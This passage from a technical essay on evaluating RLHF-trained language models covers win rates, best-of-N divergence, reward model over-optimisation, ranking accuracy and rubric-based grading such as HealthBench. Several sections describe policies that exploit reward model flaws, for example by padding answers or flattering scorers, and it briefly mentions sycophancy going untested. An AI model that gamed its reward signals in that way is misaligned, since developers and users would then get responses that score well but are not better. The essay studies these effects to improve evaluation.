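| 4 | 3.5 → 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 → 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Average difference | | 0.3 | | 1.2 |
| Reference standard deviation | | 1.5 | | 6.0 |
| Standardised gain | | **0.2** | | **0.2** |

The raw gains differ by a factor of four, but the standardised gains match. If the reference model's scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 puts the average response at about the 58th percentile of the reference model's responses. Four prompts are far too few to establish this gain, because the 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.47.

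The standardised gain depends on which model's standard deviation is used as the denominator. A reference model that writes more varied responses has a larger standard deviation, which shrinks the gain, so two published gains are comparable only if they start from the same model. The example uses one standard deviation for all prompts. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains software agents on their own comparisons of their work, instead rescales scores within each task because they aren't comparable across tasks. Rescaling this way can make a trivial difference count heavily on any task where the attempts were nearly identical.

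Removing each prompt's zero point can also discard information. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) pooled responses to 378 prompts and kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest. First subtracting the average score of separate reference responses to each prompt left the order within every prompt unchanged, but made the kept responses worse. Their average helpfulness, which people rated from 0 to 4, fell by between 0.07 and 0.33 for all six reward models. Training doesn't fix the zero points, but they had evidently tracked which prompts had good responses. This matters when choosing training data across prompts, but not when comparing two policies on the same prompts, because the zero point then cancels.

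If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, average reward equals the logit version of the win rate plus a constant, because the logit of each win probability is the difference between the two rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1-P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_0)\big]$$

As Zhang and Ranganath point out, average reward loses this justification when real preferences don't follow the formula.

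### Best-of-N sampling and its KL divergence

The simplest way to earn more reward involves no training. In best-of-N sampling, the reference model writes $N$ responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This procedure behaves like a new policy, and its distance from the reference model has a simple formula:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The KL divergence of best-of-$N$ sampling from the starting model can be derived by giving each response a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1 according to its reward. For a single response from the starting model, every value of $u$ is equally likely. The best of $N$ has density $N u^{N-1}$, which is also the ratio of a response's probability under best-of-$N$ sampling to its probability under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio for the best of $N$, $\log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log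 u]$. The average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$, so the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. This is 0.19 for two responses, 5.9 for 1,000, and only 10.0 for 60,000.

The derivation assumes that responses rarely repeat. Suppose the reference model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" the other half. The best policy always gives the better answer, and its divergence from the reference model is $\log 2$, or 0.69, however large $N$ becomes. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) therefore presents the formula as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes an estimate that accounts for the probability of the chosen response. For long open-ended responses, the difference between the formula and the actual divergence should be small.

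### Rewards that rise and then fall

Plotting gold reward against KL divergence goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They wanted to know how far a developer can push a policy towards higher scores before its responses get worse. Human labels were too expensive, partly because small effects require so many of them, so they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, and this score was the gold reward.

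Gao and colleagues had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on them, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the small models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N, and tracked the gold reward. The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. This is over-optimisation. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

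$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. In the best-of-N formula, reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it reaches $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using results with $N$ up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

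A fall in the gold reward requires reward model errors that grow as the policy produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Random noise would not be enough. Suppose the reward model's score equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Half of any rise in the score is then a rise in the gold reward, which therefore rises more slowly than the score but never drops. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example of how growing errors arise. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns that longer is always better, and the policy keeps adding text long after it has stopped helping.

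Larger reward models delayed the damage from over-optimisation. Training them on more comparisons also raised the gold reward, although no simple formula described the relationship. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

### Why one checkpoint isn't enough

The ranking of two methods can change with distance from the starting model. The gains below come from the best-of-N formula with invented constants, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for method A and $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.12$ for method B.

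| KL divergence | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 1.32 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 1.28 |

An evaluator who tested both methods at a divergence of 1 would choose A, although B's best checkpoint is much better than A's. Testing both after the same number of training steps is no more reliable, because the two models may have moved different distances from the starting model by then.

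Researchers trace the whole curve by repeating the training with different penalties $\beta$ on KL divergence. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared its method with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and found that the two curves nearly coincided and that the differences looked mostly like noise. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports that its method earned more reward at less divergence on all three of its datasets. However, for its own method, it measures divergence as a blend of the distances from the starting model and from a recent version of the policy, which may make the method look better than it is.

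Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate the highest curve that any method could reach. As in the derivation of DPO, the reward of each response equals $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for the prompt, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Averaging this over each model's responses and subtracting gives the largest possible gain for a given penalty:

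$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi^*)\big]$$

If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the new formula gives exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. The older belief that reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence is therefore correct in this special case, and they go too far in presenting the formula as disproving it.

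On a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-N stayed close to the limit along the whole curve. PPO and GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, stayed well below it. But Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the same reward that the methods were optimising, so their result only shows how efficiently each method raises that score. If the score is flawed, a more efficient method could also exploit the flaws more efficiently.

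Gao and colleagues object to using KL divergence to compare different algorithms, because a policy can move far from the starting model by changing habits that don't affect reward. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, but it reached a higher peak in gold reward. Reward at a fixed divergence is relevant to developers who want to preserve the starting model's other abilities, since KL divergence is a rough proxy for how much those abilities have changed. Developers who only want the best responses can compare peak gold reward and largely ignore divergence.

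### How much improvement the data can support

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a formula that accounts for the amount of preference data. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, so the smaller of $\log M$ and $K$ limits the gain.

Their theory imagines a huge pool of possible responses whose gold rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response has a probability $p$ of being a suitable answer to a given prompt. The reference model chooses among suitable responses without any knowledge of their rewards, and the comparisons are the only source of such knowledge. Any policy's average gain $\Delta$ over the reference model then satisfies

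$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. One uses the divergence, where a standard inequality from information theory limits the gain to at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. This limit is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. Choosing any other response gains nothing on average, since the data contain no information about it. Even with the exact rewards of those $2pM$ responses, a policy could do no better than pick the one with the highest reward. The expected maximum of $m$ draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. It grows this slowly because a new draw raises the maximum only if it beats all the previous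 ones.

Aouad and colleagues get close to this limit by picking about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and comparing every pair, which produces a complete ranking. When $M$ and $K$ are large, the resulting policy's gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the limit. The same holds if raters make random errors that follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

#### The experiment

To test the dependence on $M$, Aouad and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter reward model Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold standard. A small chat model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from LMArena, and the gold model labelled the resulting 300,000 pairs. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these labelled pairs. They then applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts, with $N$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward that each reward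 model achieved at any $N$, in units of a fixed standard deviation.

For the smallest reward model with error-free labels, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ line also fit well with larger reward models, with a third of the labels flipped at random, and with a method that reweights sampled responses instead of picking one. Across all ten settings, it explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation.

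The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to the data, but they are weaker evidence for the square root. A line in plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% in the same case and fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the smallest model had noisy labels. With the larger models and error-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ predicted significantly better.

Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the datasets grew only by adding prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied prompts. It also involved no human preferences or trained policies, and it used the gold reward to choose the best $N$, which a developer with only the trained reward model couldn't do.

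#### Small gains as the expected result

The formula has a discouraging consequence for developers who buy more data. Ignoring the constants, doubling the comparisons from 100,000 to 200,000 raises the ceiling by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 200{,}000}{\log 100{,}000}} = \sqrt{\frac{12.21}{11.51}} \approx 1.03$$

This is a 3% improvement. It becomes about 5% if only 1% of responses suit a given prompt, and about 6% if the gain instead grows as $\log M$. If the KL divergence is the tighter limit, extra data add nothing until the developer lets the policy move further from the starting model.

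Suppose 100,000 comparisons supported a gain of 1.0 on the reward scale. Doubling the dataset to 200,000 would raise the supported gain to 1.03, and raters would prefer the new policy to the old one in about 50.75% of comparisons. Detecting that preference with 90% power would take about 46,700 votes, nearly half the number of comparisons added to the dataset. The theory therefore predicts only a small measured gain from doubling the data, even when training and evaluation both go well.

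The prediction applies to adding more data of the same kind. A new training algorithm could still bring a large gain if the old one was far below the ceiling, as PPO and GRPO were in the tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues.

### The gold reward is also a model

These experiments measure how highly the gold model scores a policy, but the gold model may be wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models tend to make similar errors and that their set-up can't capture any mismatch between the labels and what people want. The trained reward model learns from the gold model's labels, so if the gold model overrates long answers, the trained model will learn to overrate them too, and a policy that pads its answers will raise both scores. A fall in gold reward is a good reason to stop training because it shows that the two models' scores have diverged, but a rise is weaker evidence, since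 it may come from a fault the models share.

One reply is to keep collecting labels as the policy changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a freshly trained reward model, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold reward. The first extra round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, the second $0.41\,\beta d$ and the third $0.29\,\beta d$.

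Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the idea in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* over four rounds, using a small policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model and repeating nearly every variant with eight random seeds. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed and turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. The best variant pooled the labels from all rounds and restarted the policy from the same point each time, and its gold reward stayed positive in the fourth round. The gap between the trained reward and the gold reward narrowed, but the gains tapered off after three rounds and a little over-optimisation remained.

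Repeated rounds thus correct the errors of the trained reward model but not those of the gold model, which supplied the labels in every round. If people supplied the labels instead, the reward would stay closer to people's judgments but would also inherit any errors that most raters share.

Another response is to average several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that a policy trained on the average of $n$ reward models falls short of the ideal result by an amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, assuming the models' errors average out to zero. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that groups of reward models were considerably harder to exploit than single ones, especially when the models came from separate pretraining runs, but policies still exploited errors that all the models in a group shared.

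Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how quickly shared errors use up the benefit. If $J$ scorers have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the error of their mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

If scorers have a correlation of 0.5, ten of them are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) object to the expense of training and running several large models. Expense matters less to an evaluator, who can score one finished set of responses with existing reward models. The correlation is harder to avoid, because different developers train on similar data.

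Agreement among scorers can't reveal an error they all share. If five scorers each give a flattering response one point too many, their scores are the same as if the response were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove in general that the scores alone can't distinguish these cases. Cole finds a similar limit with graded verdicts, where an increase caused by sycophancy can look like competence. Afrin and Shihab recommend checking the scorers against two outside measures of quality with unrelated errors, such as an exact verifier and a separate model judge. Open-ended text seldom has an exact verifier, so at least one of those measures will usually have to come from people.

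## The case for fixed pairs and written criteria

Win rates and reward scores both depend on a fresh judgment of every response a policy writes. An evaluator can avoid this by deciding in advance what counts as correct, which turns the test back into classification. One way is to check whether the policy ranks a fixed set of preference pairs as human labellers did. Another is to write a list of criteria for each prompt, so that a grader only has to mark each one as met or not met.

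### Three scores for one pair

Developers usually hold back some preference pairs from training and use them as a test. Three scores are common, and they can give conflicting results for the same pair.

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability, $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) > \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. Reward accuracy is the share in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. For a DPO policy this means the implicit reward, so the test is whether $h_\theta(y_w) > h_\theta(y_l)$, or in other words whether training shifted the policy towards the preferred response relative to the other one. The log-probability margin is $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, averaged over the pairs. (Some papers call this the preference margin, but it has nothing to do with $\delta$.)

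Take the two replies about the late assignment, with invented numbers.

| | Polite reply | Rude reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −60 | −50 | −10 |
| Log-probability under the trained policy | −57 | −52 | −5 |
| Change, $h_\theta$ | +3 | −2 | +5 |

Training raised the log-probability margin from −10 to −5, but the rude reply is still about 150 times as likely as the polite one, so ranking accuracy on this pair is 0%. Reward accuracy is 100% because training moved both probabilities in the right direction. A reported accuracy on preference pairs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is ranking accuracy or reward accuracy.

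Length also affects the ranking. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so longer responses tend to score lower, even though people tend to prefer them. If the polite reply has 40 tokens and the rude one 25, the policy's average log-probabilities per token are −1.4 and −2.1, and the polite reply ranks first by this measure. It also ranked first per token before training, at −1.5 against −2.0.

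### Cheap, repeatable and almost free of noise

Scoring a policy on fixed pairs takes one pass over each stored response. It requires no new samples or ratings, and the same policy gets the same score every time. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) used the log-probability margin for this reason in *MixDPO*, where they tested a variant of DPO that allows for stronger and weaker preferences. Their win rates depended on how they sampled responses and on a model judge's verdicts. The margin depends on neither and uses human labels.

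Fixed pairs also recover the statistical advantage of a test with an answer key, because two policies trained from the same reference model will rank most pairs the same way. If the new policy corrects the old one's ranking on 6% of the pairs and gets 2% wrong that the old one had right, the two disagree on 8% of pairs and the new policy's accuracy is 4 points higher. The formula for paired classifiers then gives $10.5 \times 0.08 / 0.04^2$, or about 525 pairs, for 90% power. Evaluators can reuse all of these pairs for the next checkpoint.

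Some noise remains because the pairs are a sample, with 425 per dataset in the experiments by Imai and colleagues, and another sample would give a somewhat different average. The labels also contain errors. If labellers err 25% of the time, as 63% agreement would imply, the net gap halves and the number of pairs needed rises from 525 to about 2,000, though these only have to be labelled once.

Imai and colleagues concede a more serious limitation. Probabilities on stored responses can't replace people's judgments of the text that a policy actually writes.

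### What ranking accuracy measures

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured the ranking accuracy of well-known open models after preference training. Most scored below 60% on common preference datasets, where random guessing would score 50%. On the validation pairs of one dataset, AlpacaFarm, four tuned models scored 40% to 42%, or 53% to 54% after an adjustment for length.

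Perfect training wouldn't necessarily reach 100% either, because the penalty for leaving the reference model holds the policy back. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefer $y_w$, and their preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the ideal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

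In the email example with $\beta = 0.1$, the logarithm of the right-hand side is $-10 + 10\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. The ideal policy ranks the pair correctly only if this is positive, which requires more than 73% of raters to prefer the polite reply. The value is +3.9 if 80% prefer it and −1.5 if 70% do, so at 70% even the ideal policy ranks the pair incorrectly.

Chen and colleagues used this formula to calculate how well each model could have done. The four models fell short of that ideal by 19 to 59 percentage points. The ideal is probably somewhat too high, because the calculation treated a preference as almost certain whenever every rater agreed, and agreement among a few raters doesn't justify that. The models may also never have trained on pairs like these.

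Neither excuse applies to another experiment, in which Chen and colleagues trained models with DPO themselves and tested them on the training pairs. When held-out loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that a 2.8-billion-parameter model originally ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the gap between the two responses in pairs the model already ranked correctly.

This happens because the DPO loss depends on the change from the reference model, so it can fall a long way before the ranking flips. If the reference model favours the worse response by a log-ratio of $c$, the ranking becomes correct only when the loss on that pair falls to $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. In the email example, $c$ is 10 and the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.31, but the training in the table only reduced it to 0.47. With $c = 50$, it would have to fall below 0.007. Large values of $c$ arise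 easily in long responses, and the pairs that Chen and colleagues identified as hard to learn were much longer than the easy ones.

Ranking accuracy therefore mostly reflects the reference model. A low score is weak evidence that preference training failed, and a substantial improvement may change the score only slightly. Reward accuracy subtracts the reference model's contribution, so it changes more readily with training, but users see responses sampled from the trained model itself, not from a ratio of probabilities. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more relevant in practice, although they don't recommend it as a measure of quality.

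#### Where ranking and writing part ways

They then compared ranking accuracy with win rate at successive checkpoints of a DPO run, using GPT-4 to judge 500 responses. Early in training, the two rose together. Once the policy had moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still improving. In a second experiment, they varied the reference model's influence on the loss, and the two scores moved together only when that influence was strong.

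With 500 judgments, each win rate has a 95% interval of about 4 points either side, and the results come from one small model, so they can't reliably predict where the turning point lies for another policy. The direction makes sense, however, because the stored responses came from another source, and the policy's own responses resemble them less as training continues. The ability to rank the stored responses therefore becomes weaker evidence about the new ones. This is a practical instance of Zhang and Ranganath's example, in which a policy ranks every stored pair correctly but then writes a third, worse response.

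An evaluator could replace the stored pairs with fresh ones sampled from the current policy, but having to label them would remove most of the method's cost advantage. Fixed pairs are most useful as a quick check between proper tests of the policies' outputs, when the policies being compared have stayed close to the same reference model.

### When an accurate reward model teaches slowly

Developers also use fixed pairs to evaluate reward models, which seems a better fit because reward models score responses rather than write them. Still, a reward model's accuracy on the pairs isn't enough to predict how good a policy it will produce.

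Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of each sampled response according to how far its reward is above or below the average. If all the responses the policy is likely to generate get nearly the same reward, those differences are close to zero and the policy hardly changes. Accuracy does not measure this because it depends only on the order of the rewards.

Suppose a policy writes a good and a bad response equally often for every prompt. Reward model A always scores the good one 0.51 and the bad one 0.50. Reward model B scores one response 0.9 and the other 0.1, and gives the good one the higher score on only 70% of prompts. Model A is perfectly accurate, and its average gap in favour of the good response is 0.01. Model B's average gap is $0.7 \times 0.8 - 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. In the simplest setting, where the policy learns each prompt separately, true quality initially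 rises 32 times as fast under model B as under model A.

If model A's scores were merely small, multiplying them all by 80 would solve the problem. The problem is harder to fix when most of a reward model's range covers responses that the policy would never write, such as gibberish, and plausible responses get nearly the same score.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this. The time needed to achieve a given gain grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across responses that the policy is likely to write. Cutting this variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold.

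They tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with an existing reward model as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also built one that ranked responses exactly as the gold reward did but gave them scores that were closer together. All scores were on a common scale.

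| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold ranking, squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, even training on the gold reward worked less well than training on one of the imperfect models.

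After one pass, the correlation between reward variance and the rise in gold reward was 0.83, while the correlation for accuracy was negative. The negative figure is weak evidence against accurate reward models, because it comes from about half a dozen models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. An average of accuracy and variance predicted the rise best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy also helps later, since gains from the imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse, and accurate models typically needed less KL divergence to reach the same gold reward.

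Razin and colleagues also paired several policies with four public reward models and found that no single reward model was best for every policy. One fixed leaderboard of reward models therefore can't be right for every developer.

DPO has a similar weakness. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* that a prompt can cause only a small update when the policy's responses to it are about equally preferable. They give the example "Are you an AI assistant?" Training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the most varied preferences gave better results than training on all of them. But a plain average over fixed pairs gives uninformative prompts the same weight as informative ones.

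#### Testing reward models by what they produce

The direct test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and ask people whether they like the result. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this for nine reward models and checked which tests that need fewer resources would have predicted the outcome.

One of the tests that need less compute is the best-of-$K$ curve, which applies best-of-$N$ sampling (with $K$ in place of $N$) to questions with checkable answers and records how often the chosen response is correct. If 30% of a model's responses are correct, a perfect reward model would pick a correct one with probability $1 - 0.7^K$, which is 76% at $K = 4$ and 99.7% at $K = 16$. A reward model that did no better than chance would stay at 30%. A curve that rises and then falls shows over-optimisation. Frick and colleagues tested $K$ up to 32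 on five benchmarks, and the curves for many reward models rose and then fell on the programming benchmark.

For the direct test, the researchers used each reward model to select preference pairs from the same 128,000 responses, and trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes. The best copy scored 38 rating points above the original model, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against it. Four of the nine copies scored below the original, but by less than the margin of error.

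Plain accuracy on human preference pairs predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77, and the best-of-$K$ figures did less well. Scores on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark made partly of deliberately altered responses, correlated negatively with the ratings, so choosing among these nine models by RewardBench score would have tended to favour the lower-rated ones.

Nine models are too few for much confidence in any of these correlations. The 95% interval around 0.77 would run from about 0.2 to 0.95 even if the researchers had chosen a single metric in advance, but they compared a dozen metrics in many categories.

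This result need not contradict that of Razin and colleagues, because the two experiments used the reward models differently. Frick and colleagues took each reward model's top response as the preferred one and a response from a random place in its ranking as the dispreferred one. Only the order of the scores affected the training data, so it did no harm if a reward model scored responses almost equally. Razin and colleagues used the scores themselves in reinforcement learning. Accuracy on fixed pairs is therefore a reasonable way to choose a reward model for labelling data or for best-of-$N$ sampling, where only the order matters. It is less reliable for choosing one for reinforcement learning.

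### Marking against a list

Written criteria avoid the main defect of fixed pairs, because the policy writes a new response and the grader scores it. The best-known example is OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025. Its 5,000 health conversations each end with a message that the model must answer. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark of the same type, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Similar criteria now exist for other professional work and for questions about code.

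Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative values for things that a response shouldn't do. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give the scoring rule. If $p_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j p_j m_j}{\sum_{j:\,p_j>0} p_j}$$

and a final step raises negative results to 0. One of their examples concerns a haemophilia patient who keeps bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure is falling. The list awards 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor, and it deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The response in the example mentioned fluids, gave no dose and never told the user to call for help.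 Its score is $(7 - 10)/25 = -0.12$, which becomes 0.

A score based on written criteria is meaningful without a baseline for comparison, and readers can see which criteria the response lost points on. A developer whose response loses a head-to-head vote learns only that it lost.

#### What eleven marks are worth

Several marks on one response also carry more information than a single verdict. Suppose a grader marks two policies' responses to the same prompts against $K$ equally weighted criteria. Let $d$ be the share of criteria on which the two policies get different marks, $g$ the net gap in favour of the new policy, and $\rho$ the average correlation between those differences within a prompt. The number of prompts needed is then roughly

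$$n \approx \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2\, d}{g^2} \times \frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{K}$$

The first fraction is the formula for a pair of classifiers. The second adjusts for $K$ marks per response. With $d = 0.2$, a net gap of 5 points, 90% power and 11 criteria, the full expression gives the following.

| Correlation between marks | Prompts needed | Equivalent independent marks per response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 11 |
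| 0.1 | 153 | 5.5 |
| 0.3 | 306 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 459 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 841 | 1 |

A forced-choice vote needs about 4,200 prompts to detect a net gap of 5 points. This gap and the one for written criteria are in different units, so the comparison favours written criteria. Even so, written criteria probably do need fewer prompts whenever they cover what has improved.

The saving shrinks as the correlation between criteria rises, and there are good reasons to expect some correlation. In the haemophilia example, two of the four criteria cover almost the same thing. Opening the response by telling the user to call for help would gain 10 points and avoid a 10-point deduction, so that one sentence would raise the score from 0 to 0.68. A policy that generally writes fuller answers will also meet several criteria at once. If the correlation is 0.3, at least about 250 prompts are needed, however many criteria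 are used.

HealthBench therefore has at most 5,000 independent observations, however many criteria its physicians wrote. Treating each mark as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. Resampling whole conversations instead of single marks avoids this error.

### Whether graders agree

Experts in *MKA* agreed almost perfectly on narrow criteria, but physicians in HealthBench disagreed more often. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 marks that physicians gave when OpenAI checked its grader. In each case, usually two physicians marked one response against one criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

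Agreement of about 78% sounds good, but the physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people who said "met" at random that often would agree in 65% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{a - a_c}{1 - a_c}$$

where $a$ is the observed agreement and $a_c$ the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa is about 0.38. Raters who choose between two responses and agree 73% to 76% of the time, as in the figures that Shen and colleagues cite, have a kappa of roughly 0.46 to 0.52. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since kappa tends to be low when most marks are the same, and the physicians were checking only 34 broad criteria that recur across many conversations. More specific criteria may do better. Still, a yes-or-no format clearly doesn't guarantee agreement.

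A physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so differences in strictness were not the main cause of disagreement. The wording of the criterion explained 15.8%, and most of the rest was specific to the case. Physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on borderline ones, although part of this pattern was inevitable because Borgohain and Mariathas used the same marks to measure both quality and disagreement. Disagreement was also more common when the conversation left out information or was ambiguous, but not when the medicine itself was uncertain. Evaluators can fill in missing information, so better prompts might reduce disagreement a little, but missing or ambiguous information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

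Model graders are far more consistent with themselves, although this doesn't rule out bias. In *Rubricon* (2026), which generates criteria automatically, GPT-5 mini gave the same mark on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, a model gave the same mark in all five runs on 99.2% of items.

Agreement between different model graders varies more. Kappa was 0.75 to 0.84 in *SWE Atlas*, where each criterion was written to check one thing and need no outside context. It was only 0.53 in *Autorubric* (2026), which had two models mark research reports. The graders agreed most on the weakest of three systems (0.65) and least on the strongest (0.40), and kappa fell to 0.31 on the strongest system's most important criteria. Both graders notice the same missing items in a poor report, but the items left to dispute in a good report are mostly debatable.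 Preference optimisation typically makes a good model slightly better, so its gains are likely to fall among the criteria that graders mark least reliably.

The wording of criteria also matters. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that a judge applying a requirement such as "does not overstate certainty" must still decide what overstating means. In *RubricsTree* (2026), a method for evaluating health assistants, splitting an overall verdict into definite questions raised a model grader's agreement with clinicians from a kappa of 0.43 to 0.79. Deng, Farber and Tang (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, found that a model matched expert marks on students' short answers well when only two marks were possible, but less well as the number of possible marks rose. Evaluators must therefore weigh agreement with experts against sensitivity, because Cole's experiments showed that pass/fail marks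 can hide small changes that three grades reveal.

### What the list leaves out

Written criteria can only measure the qualities their writers thought to include. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the GPT-4o launch tested for sycophancy, and adding more criteria for accuracy and completeness would still have left it untested.

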